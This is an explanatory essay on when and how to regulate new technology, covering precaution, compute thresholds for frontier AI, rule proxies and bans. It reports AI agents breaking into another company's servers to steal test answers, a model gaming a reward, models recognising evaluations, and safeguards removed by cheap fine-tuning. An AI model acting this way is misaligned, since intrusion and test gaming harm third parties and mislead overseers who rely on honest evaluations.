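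American food law had a rule of the first sort for decades. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer in animals, Congress banned any food additive found to do so. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule, which it did not do until 1996.

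Most of the evidence for the pacing problem consists of hard cases like this one, which Crootof and Ard think give a false picture of the law. They add that lawmakers could not examine every small innovation, and that existing law, social norms and markets together deal with many of them. Moving quickly can also waste effort. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected governments to be able to control the weather soon, and some proposed whole new legal regimes for it, but the technologies never arrived.

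Speed is therefore a poor guide to which inventions need attention. Parson's review suggests that a new way of causing harm predicts difficulty better than a new technology does. The pacing problem also has a different remedy from Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators who know what to do but act slowly can delegate to an agency that can update its rules faster. A faster procedure doesn't help when nobody yet knows what the technology will do, because the rules would still be guesses. Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, no longer looks for one solution and recommends combining several imperfect tools.

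### The burden of proof

Someone has to bear the risk of error while the evidence is incomplete. The permissive approach puts the burden of proof on people who fear a technology, and the precautionary approach puts it on those who want to use the technology. Some economists and lawyers would rather compare costs and benefits without either presumption. Crootof and Ard reply that such a comparison takes time, and the law must either allow or restrict the technology in the meantime. A government that waits for the analysis before regulating has chosen the permissive approach.

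The precautionary principle, the usual name for the case for early restriction, has several versions that require very different things.

| Version | What it requires | What happens while the evidence is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Lawmakers may not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay | They are free to act but do not have to |
| Burden-shifting | Supporters of the technology must justify lifting a restriction | The restriction stays, but supporters can overcome it with evidence |
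| Strong | The state bans the technology until its safety is firmly established | The ban stays, whatever people lose by it |

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects, partly because the principle does not specify how much evidence is enough or what the measures should be. The version that shifts the burden of proof has more practical effect, as American drug approval shows.

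The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong precautionary principle in "The Paralyzing Principle" (2002–2003). Doing nothing also has risks, so a rule against every action that has not been proved safe would forbid inaction as well. Suppose a company has developed a cancer drug that may have lethal side effects. Selling it now could kill some patients, but if the company spends another two years testing it, others whom the drug would have saved could die. The strong principle rules out both choices and so gives no guidance. Sunstein suspects that people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

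Noah Sachs replied in "Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics" (2011). The strong principle he defends is the burden-shifting version, a presumption that a technology's supporters can rebut. According to Crootof and Ard, he observes that many licensing and approval statutes already combine a default prohibition with procedures for handling the known risks of prohibition. For example, an agency could let dying patients take a drug before the trials are complete.

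This answers the charge of paralysis, because an official who can grant exceptions can compare the two risks. It also gives up the demand for firm proof of safety, so Sunstein's objection to the strong version, taken literally, still holds. Exceptions also deal best with losses people can identify. Doctors can point to patients who need an unapproved drug, but when an inventor gives up on a product, nobody knows who would have benefited from it.

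Sunstein does not reject precaution altogether. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his suggestion that the precautionary principle might become an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That version would not apply to most inventions, so the debate becomes which technologies it should cover.

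### Which mistakes people correct

If the chosen presumption proves wrong, someone has to campaign to change it. Crootof and Ard use public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, to predict who will succeed. The makers of a safe technology lose a lot of money if the state wrongly restricts it, so they will fight the rule, whereas the victims of a harmful technology that the state wrongly permits are often too scattered to organise. On this view, a mistaken restriction is more likely to be temporary than a mistaken permission, which is a reason for precaution in doubtful cases.

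Leaded petrol fits the theory well. Experts recognised the danger to public health as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for more than 50 years, partly by obscuring the data. Genus and Stirling add that one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Historians associate him with the demand "show me the data", which put the burden of proof on those who thought lead was poisoning people.

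Other cases fit less well. American regulators took a precautionary approach to food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, and may have missed a chance to prevent many deaths from infection. The people it would have saved could not know who they were, so they could campaign no more easily than the victims of lead. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. If so, a large industry with strong reasons to fight the regulation failed for decades to correct the mistake.

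A restriction may also suit the biggest companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that well-organised firms such as Google and Facebook tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A 2024 Mississippi law requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Large platforms can afford age verification, so they have less reason to campaign for repeal, and companies that do not exist yet cannot campaign for it.

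The public does not always lose. In Parson's account, supporters of pollution control often lose at first, but their position improves as the damage grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Government can act much faster when the victims have political power. About a year after deepfakes became widely known, Congress required the intelligence services to warn it about foreign deepfakes aimed at American politics.

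The asymmetry therefore holds mainly where a restriction hurts a few established companies and benefits none of their competitors. The leading AI developers fit that description only in part. They are rich enough to fight a rule that stops them from launching a model, but they might welcome an expensive safety procedure that keeps smaller competitors out.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later. They were thinking of natural areas, which nobody can restore once they are developed. The same reasoning applies to new technology. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, with a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of doing irreversible damage of 50, and that waiting causes a loss of 1.

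| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth and launch only if the technology is safe | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing and launch anyway | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 | 3 |

Launching now has a positive expected value, so a simple cost-benefit comparison would approve it. Waiting to learn whether the launch is dangerous has twice the expected value, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. That information is worth 5, so waiting for it makes sense if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 5. If the delay still reduces the payoff by 1, waiting is better whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. But someone who waits and learns nothing faces the same choice as before and is 1 worse off.

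The case for delay therefore depends on what people will learn in the meantime. The test also has to be fairly accurate. One that catches 70% of dangerous technologies but wrongly fails 30% of safe ones gives an expected value of 3.8, slightly less than launching at once. Some effects appear only when many people use a technology, and people learn very little about those effects from a delay without any use. Crootof and Ard suggest using the period of restriction for controlled studies, or requiring developers to hand over information, which is more useful than just waiting.

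Irreversibility matters just as much. If the owner could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing 5 instead of 50, launching now would be worth 8.5, more than waiting for a perfect test. The same reasoning underlies Collingridge's preference for technologies whose mistakes can be corrected with little loss.

The calculation changes again if there is a rival. In a hypothetical case, two developers could each gain 10 from the same technology, but if it is dangerous, a launch by either would make both lose 50. If both wait and learn the truth, each can expect 8. If only one launches immediately, it can expect 4, while the other can expect 3 because it faces the same danger and also loses by delaying. Each does best by waiting if the other waits and by launching if the other launches, so a credible assurance that the other will wait might be enough to make both wait.

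A prize for being first would make an agreement much harder to keep. If launching alone raised the gain from 10 to 15, and so the expected value to 8.5, each developer would launch even if it trusted the other to wait. They would then need a way to check on each other and a penalty for breaking the agreement. None of this applies if the damage would fall only on the developer that launches, because the other can wait, watch and still expect 8.

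### When to regulate AI

Dickinson would leave it mostly to courts to adapt the law to new technology. Existing law already covers fraud, injury and broken contracts, whatever tool a person uses, and judges can extend it case by case. Dickinson describes a recurring pattern in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church praised printing as a "divine art" before it came to see the press as a threat. Comic books, radio and video games later caused similar alarm.

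Dickinson adds that legislators lack the detailed, constantly changing knowledge needed to write good rules for AI. Agencies face so many procedural requirements that they avoid revising their existing rules. Like Easterbrook, Dickinson therefore treats the pacing problem as a reason to write fewer rules about particular technologies. Dickinson does not rule out new law but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

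This approach suits harms that occur often and one at a time. Dickinson discusses defamation by language models, for example, where one judge's poor decision leaves other judges free to do better in the next case. The history of moral panics is less relevant to a technology that might injure many people at once. History also includes lead and chlorofluorocarbons, where the response came too late for many people. Courts also usually need a victim and a breach of an existing duty before they can act. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They believe that releasing a similarly capable model without warning could have caused serious harm and would probably have been legal.

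Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate while imposing few restrictions for now. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They expect the military uses alone to make some government oversight unavoidable. They want governments to start preparing immediately because an agency needs years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information. Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for employees who reveal dangers, government testing of models and better security for model weights.

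They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense. They would be much more careful about harming innovation. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the federal government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws, because Congress passes so few statutes that it would probably not replace or repeal the ban for years. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a bill.

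Winter and Bullock's measures would help people learn more, which is the benefit of waiting, and would impose little burden. But companies would continue to launch models in the meantime, so the strategy works only if the government sees a danger before the damage becomes irreversible and can then act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They do suggest rules that take effect when a stated event occurs. Such rules would shorten the delay before the government acts, if lawmakers can describe the right event in advance.

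Arbel and colleagues think that regulators should try to prevent plausible worst cases instead of waiting years or decades for the uncertainty to resolve. They would regulate AI during research and development as well as in particular uses. One of their examples is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help a user obtain a deadly influenza virus. After the researchers spent about $200 on further training, the model gave detailed advice. Arbel and colleagues note that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment is better evidence about control than about weapons, since a developer that has published a model's weights cannot prevent other people from removing its safeguards.

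For uncertain catastrophes, Arbel and colleagues favour a maximin rule, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the numerical example, the worst outcome is a loss of 50 from launching now, a loss of 1 from waiting for a perfect test, and 0 from abandoning the technology. A strict maximin rule would therefore select abandonment and give up an expected gain of 8. Arbel and colleagues do not recommend this. They say that regulation need not mean a ban, that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, and that later generations could still decide to speed up.

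Winter and Bullock doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the overall danger, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They add that advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, the worst case of abandoning AI is also catastrophic, so the maximin rule no longer clearly favours restraint and Sunstein's objection applies again. A government would have to judge which catastrophe is more likely. The rule appealed to its supporters because it seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

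When to act also depends on whether smaller accidents would come first. People had half a century of evidence about leaded petrol and could still take the lead out afterwards. A government that expects AI to fail as gradually can build expertise and tighten the rules as problems appear. One that thinks the first serious failure could be irreversible has to set conditions before launch, using evidence it knows is incomplete.

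## What a rule should attach to

A lawmaker who sets conditions on a technology must specify what the conditions apply to. Lawyers call this the regulatory target, and it can be an artifact, an actor or an activity. Road law uses all three. A car must have working brakes no matter who owns it, a driver must hold a licence no matter which car they drive, and nobody may drive drunk, even with a licence and working brakes.

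Artifact rules work best when the danger is built into an artifact that few factories make, because inspectors can check it before it spreads. They do little about careless users. Actor rules suit dangers that depend on skill or organisation, as in surgery, but they do not cover people outside the regulated class, such as Americans who print guns at home for their own use. Activity rules follow the harm most closely, but officials have to find out about the activity, which may happen in private and in many places.

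With AI, a rule might attach to an artifact such as a chip or a trained model, an actor such as a developer or a data centre, or an activity such as training a model or using one to screen job applicants. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer published by the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm as precisely as they can, and the actor best placed to prevent it. If a bank's lending software discriminates, that actor may well be the bank. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, the actor is more likely to be the developer, who can change the model before releasing it.

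### Rules that name a technology and rules that do not

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thinks that "technology" is usually a poor regulatory target. One reason is that general law already covers most inventions. "Adapting the Law to Technological Change" (2003) notes that killing is murder whatever the weapon. "How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology" (2013) adds that governments regulate technologies for the same reasons they regulate anything else, such as a danger to health or a market failure. Technology regulation therefore makes little sense as a category with its own purpose.

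In this view, special trouble comes from change. The problems that *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) traces to change largely match the doubts that Crootof and Ard describe about what the law is and what it should be.

The word "technology" is also very broad. Crootof and Ard use it for any tool, process or technique that extends human capability, a definition that includes pencils. Kaminski (2023) observes that when lawyers speak of technology, they almost always mean how people adopt and use an object rather than the object itself. If so, many rules that appear to regulate an object actually regulate an activity.

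These arguments favour technology-neutral rules, which describe conduct or a result without naming the means. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, covers both a prejudiced manager and a biased program, and nobody has to amend it when employers buy new software. Technology-specific rules are still very common. Dickinson estimates that the federal government alone produces hundreds of proposals a year to "future proof" the law, typically by targeting a particular technological threat.

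Paul Ohm, an American law professor, makes the best case for specific rules in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws" (2010). A surveillance statute balances police powers against privacy. If it names a technology, it loses its force as people stop using that technology, and the legislature has to set the balance again. A neutral statute applies the old balance to inventions that nobody had in mind when it was written.

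American law on recording telephone numbers shows the danger of technology-neutral wording. Since 1986 the police have needed a court order to record the numbers a person dials, but that order is much easier to get than a warrant to listen to the calls. In 2001 Congress rewrote the statute in neutral terms that also cover the internet. The statute still excludes the contents of messages, but a web address can show what someone is reading, which is much more than a telephone number reveals.

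Ohm's argument works when someone powerful needs a new law from the legislature. Police forces and prosecutors readily ask for powers they lack. But when a specific rule restraining a company becomes obsolete, the company has no reason to ask for a new one, so the people the rule protected have to campaign for it. A legislature that writes specific rules for AI developers therefore cannot assume that it will revisit the subject when those rules fail.

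### How a proxy comes apart from its purpose

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose doesn't call for and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that its purpose does call for, and the same rule can be both.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule is over-inclusive if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also keeps out electric cars. It is under-inclusive if its purpose is to prevent loud music, because people can still carry in a loudspeaker. "Vehicle" is a proxy, a feature that officials can easily recognise and that stands in for the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

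Lawmakers often have good reason to accept a rough proxy. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer noted that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification", adapted from AI research, for cases where a rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it learned to score more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. In law, a rule's purpose corresponds to winning the race, its text to the points, and its practical effects to what the boat did.

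A treaty can fail in the same way. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never "in orbit". The missile could evade the American early-warning system. The two countries did not agree on a ban that covered such missiles until 1979.

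American export controls on supercomputers are a closer precedent for AI, because they too used a threshold based on computing operations. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer above 195 MTOPS. Foreign manufacturers soon sold machines that fast, so American companies lost sales and the rule didn't keep the machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, to 85,000. From 1991 to 2000, the limit doubled roughly once a year.

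By then the proxy had a worse problem, because in the late 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A buyer could stay below any limit on each machine and still assemble a forbidden amount of computing power, so changing the limit would not have helped. The government still kept controls based on MTOPS until 2006, and according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, they were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

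### What counts as a frontier model

"Frontier model" is a proxy too. Policymakers generally use the term for highly capable general models that might have dangerous abilities, but a small specialised model could also be dangerous. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed one such case by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations instead of the main threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

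California kept the larger number in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come later in training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

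Such definitions can serve two purposes, but a fixed compute threshold serves neither for long. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, whose abilities nobody has seen before, should rise if developers use more compute each year. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute.

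### Comparing the triggers

Besides compute, lawmakers can tie a rule to another technical measure that OpenAI has proposed, to test results, to a company's size or to what people use a model for.

| Trigger | Example | What a regulator must measure | Who can evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act, 10^26 in SB 53 | Number of chips, running time and efficiency, mostly from the developer's records | Developers who train efficiently or learn from a stronger model's outputs | Quickly, as algorithms improve |
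| Pretraining loss | Shared limits proposed by OpenAI | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | Developers who put more effort into later training | Quickly, if later training drives progress |
| Tested capability | A score on a set of difficult tasks | What the model can do when testers try hard to find out | Developers who test carelessly, or whose models recognise a test | The idea lasts but each test wears out |
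| Developer revenue | $500 million a year in SB 53 | Company accounts | Laboratories that have rich investors and few sales | Slowly, with inflation and the growth of the industry |
| Kind of use | Hiring and credit scoring in the EU AI Act | What thousands of customers do | Users who hide or mislabel what they do | Slowly, except that new uses fall outside the list |

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so a duty can begin before the model exists. A regulator can also roughly check the figure against the hardware. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and averages 40% of that in practice, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 operations. Working together, 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. A project of that size is hard to conceal from the companies that supply the chips and electricity.

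The threshold also spares small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in 2024, defended it as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. Officials could set the threshold just above the current generation, test any model that crossed it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. The article accepted that compute is a poor indicator of harms such as racial bias, and that the threshold alone should not determine whether a company may release a model. Its evidence was that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

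### How quickly a compute threshold ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 6^*t* operations after *t* years. The second column below uses that estimate, and the third uses a rate half as large.

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Operations needed if it improves threefold a year |
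|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

At the sixfold rate, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the European threshold, which is a tenth of California's, after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes about 25 months. The estimate is an average across many abilities, so some will fall below the threshold sooner than others.

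The same progress also makes a fixed threshold over-inclusive. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is already becoming outdated. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. This undermines the observation behind the 2024 case for thresholds, though the threshold may still catch some models, since Kaplan said only "most". Vladimir Nesov guessed in a LessWrong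 discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded 10^26.

California had already met a related problem with SB 53, its AI safety law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported for the news site Mission Local that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

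Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, later attributed the gap to the compute threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). The statute's list of reportable incidents may also have contributed, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that requirement.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. The lower threshold would therefore roughly restore the law's original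 reach, but it too would become outdated as the computation needed kept falling.

### Measuring the model instead

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as a measure closer to ability. In pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

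Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining algorithms. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. IT之家 reported the capability index figures Kaplan used to make this point.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
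| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to find ways of manipulating the measure once a rule depends on it. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the intended task, as the boat did. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with other checks, such as measuring how much AI speeds up research and placing outside auditors inside companies.

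Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to the purpose of the rule, but a tester can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer that wants to stay below a limit also has little reason to look hard. Kaplan warns that newer models are more aware of being evaluated, which makes good results harder to trust. A single score also hides differences between abilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped its general index without leading on software engineering, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering result. Tests also come late, because the developer must first build the model, or at least an early version of it.

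### General-purpose models as a target

Some critics think any trigger based on the model is a mistake. The same model can write a wedding speech, review a contract and suggest a diagnosis, so a rule about the model may miss the use that creates the risk. Testing is difficult without a particular task to test for. Several companies may also share responsibility, because one trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the product. And a hospital knows more than a distant developer about what happens when a diagnosis is wrong. These critics would therefore attach rules to uses, as the EU AI Act does in part.

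The case for regulating uses is convincing for harms that arise in a particular setting, such as unfair hiring, but it fails for harms that occur before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule about hospitals, employers or banks would not have applied. Rules on use are also weak against criminals, who do not register their activities. And if a fault lies in the model itself, the developer can correct it for everyone who uses the model through its servers, instead of leaving thousands of customers to find their own remedies. Lawmakers therefore have reason to regulate both models and their uses, as the European Union has done.

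### Keeping a trigger useful

A legislature can avoid proxies by writing the purpose into the rule. The American antitrust statute of 1890 makes contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal, and courts have applied it to industries its drafters did not foresee. A California state report of November 2026 proposes something similar for emergencies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, without relying on a compute threshold.

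Broad wording can also criminalize ordinary behavior. A computer crime statute that Congress passed in 1984 came to forbid access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that made it a crime to share a password with a partner or look at social media at work, and prosecutors charged several people with little more than breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the meaning. Direct rules therefore suit rare and serious interventions better than everyday duties, because companies need to know in advance whether everyday duties apply to them. When everyday rules use a number, legislators can at least state its purpose alongside it to guide judges.

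Another remedy is to let an agency change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the compute figure in the AI Act, and can also designate a model that falls below it based on other evidence, such as test results and number of users. In California, the state's technology department can only advise the legislature, which must itself make any change to who is covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53.

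The speed of updating a rule matters because companies design products around fixed limits. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall just outside the limits. A year after imposing the restrictions, the Commerce Department extended them to the modified chips. The new rule took effect in less than a week, but Nvidia had already had months to sell the chips.

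Even if an agency revises its threshold on schedule, the threshold can become outdated between revisions. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the agency revises the threshold annually, a number that is right in January is six times too high by December. To avoid missing any models it means to cover, the agency would have to start the year with a number six times lower, which would also cover some weaker models for most of the year. Revising the number also doesn't help once the unit is no longer a good measure, as happened with supercomputers when engineers started building clusters.

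Using several triggers helps only if lawmakers combine them well. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold, which protects small companies but leaves more developers uncovered. A company with $2 billion in revenue avoids these duties if it trains its best model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold. A laboratory with a much larger model but no revenue has only a few lighter duties. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover both developers, but also many large AI companies whose models pose no unusual danger. To catch dangerous models, a better law might require testing above a low compute threshold and reserve the heavier duties for models that do badly in the tests.

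The last option is to regulate the company as a whole. A company's revenue or total computing power does not depend on how it divides training between models, and a rule at this level can cover models the company uses only internally. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to research on new capabilities. In one illustration, a company that agrees to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat simple logs, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

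Such a rule works as long as the danger comes from a few companies with large data centres. It does not cover someone who downloads published weights or steals unpublished ones. And if the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a small laboratory could, in two years, match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using about a thirty-sixth of the compute.

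## Bans and moratoria

Once lawmakers have decided what a rule should apply to, their simplest option is to forbid it. Bans differ in which act they forbid, whom they exempt, how anyone would discover a breach, what penalty an offender faces and how the ban ends.

### The parts of a ban

A technology usually moves from research to production, possession, sale and use, and a ban can start at any of these stages. The American ban on supersonic flight over land starts at use, so anyone in the United States may still design, build and own a supersonic airliner. The Chemical Weapons Convention starts at development. An earlier ban prevents more harm, but it also stops harmless work and is harder to enforce. A sonic boom can be heard for miles, whereas a forbidden biology experiment can look just like a permitted one. A later ban suits objects that officials can find and confiscate, but not an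 AI model with published weights, because nobody can recall all the copies.

A full ban prohibits making, selling or using a technology and has no planned end. A ban on uses leaves the technology legal but forbids some applications, such as identifying strangers in a crowd by their faces. A moratorium is a temporary prohibition on a whole technology or a single use. These names are a poor guide to how long a prohibition will last. Legislators can repeal a permanent ban after a year, and a moratorium can last for decades if its end depends on something that never happens.

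Most bans have exceptions, which are an obvious route for evasion. For example, a laboratory may need dangerous germs to make either vaccines or weapons. An exception based on purpose therefore requires inspectors to judge intent rather than just measure an amount, as they would for an exception based on quantity.

The effect of a penalty depends on the chance of detection. In a simple version of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, a ban deters a firm if *pF > G*, where *p* is the chance that officials catch the firm, *F* is the penalty and *G* is its gain from breaking the rule. If officials catch one offender in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain. That may be more than the firm owns, so legislators also threaten managers with prison or companies with closure.

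A ban can end on a fixed date, after a review or when a stated event occurs. If it ends on a fixed date, often called a sunset, its supporters must win the argument again to renew it. If it ends when an event occurs, its length depends partly on who controls that event. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. A deadlock in Congress would extend the moratorium indefinitely.

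### Four cases from science and aviation

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but held off when colleagues warned that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next, so the pause had a planned way to end.

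About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained prohibited. A university could lose its grants for ignoring the guidelines, but they did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

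Historians know of no breach of the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments. But the pause lasted only seven months and mainly affected laboratories that relied on public grants and had nothing to sell yet. It is good evidence that scientists can keep to a narrow pause until a planned meeting, but weaker evidence of how companies with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted much longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon made it a crime to produce a child that way. A British statute from 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning skips fertilisation, so on 15 November 2001 the High Court held that the statute did not cover cloned embryos. Within 19 days Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo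 in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Parliament deliberately did not ban the earlier step of creating the embryo, so British scientists may still clone embryos for research if they have a licence.

Governments could not agree on a worldwide ban on human cloning. Some would accept only a treaty against all of it, including the cloning of embryos for research, while others wanted to protect that research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. The US Congress divided over the same question and never passed a federal ban.

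The ban on human cloning is only part of the reason nobody has produced a verified cloned child. Cloning also often fails. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the Chinese scientists who reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018 transferred 79 embryos to get two surviving animals. Most infertile couples also have better options, so few people have reason to campaign against the ban.

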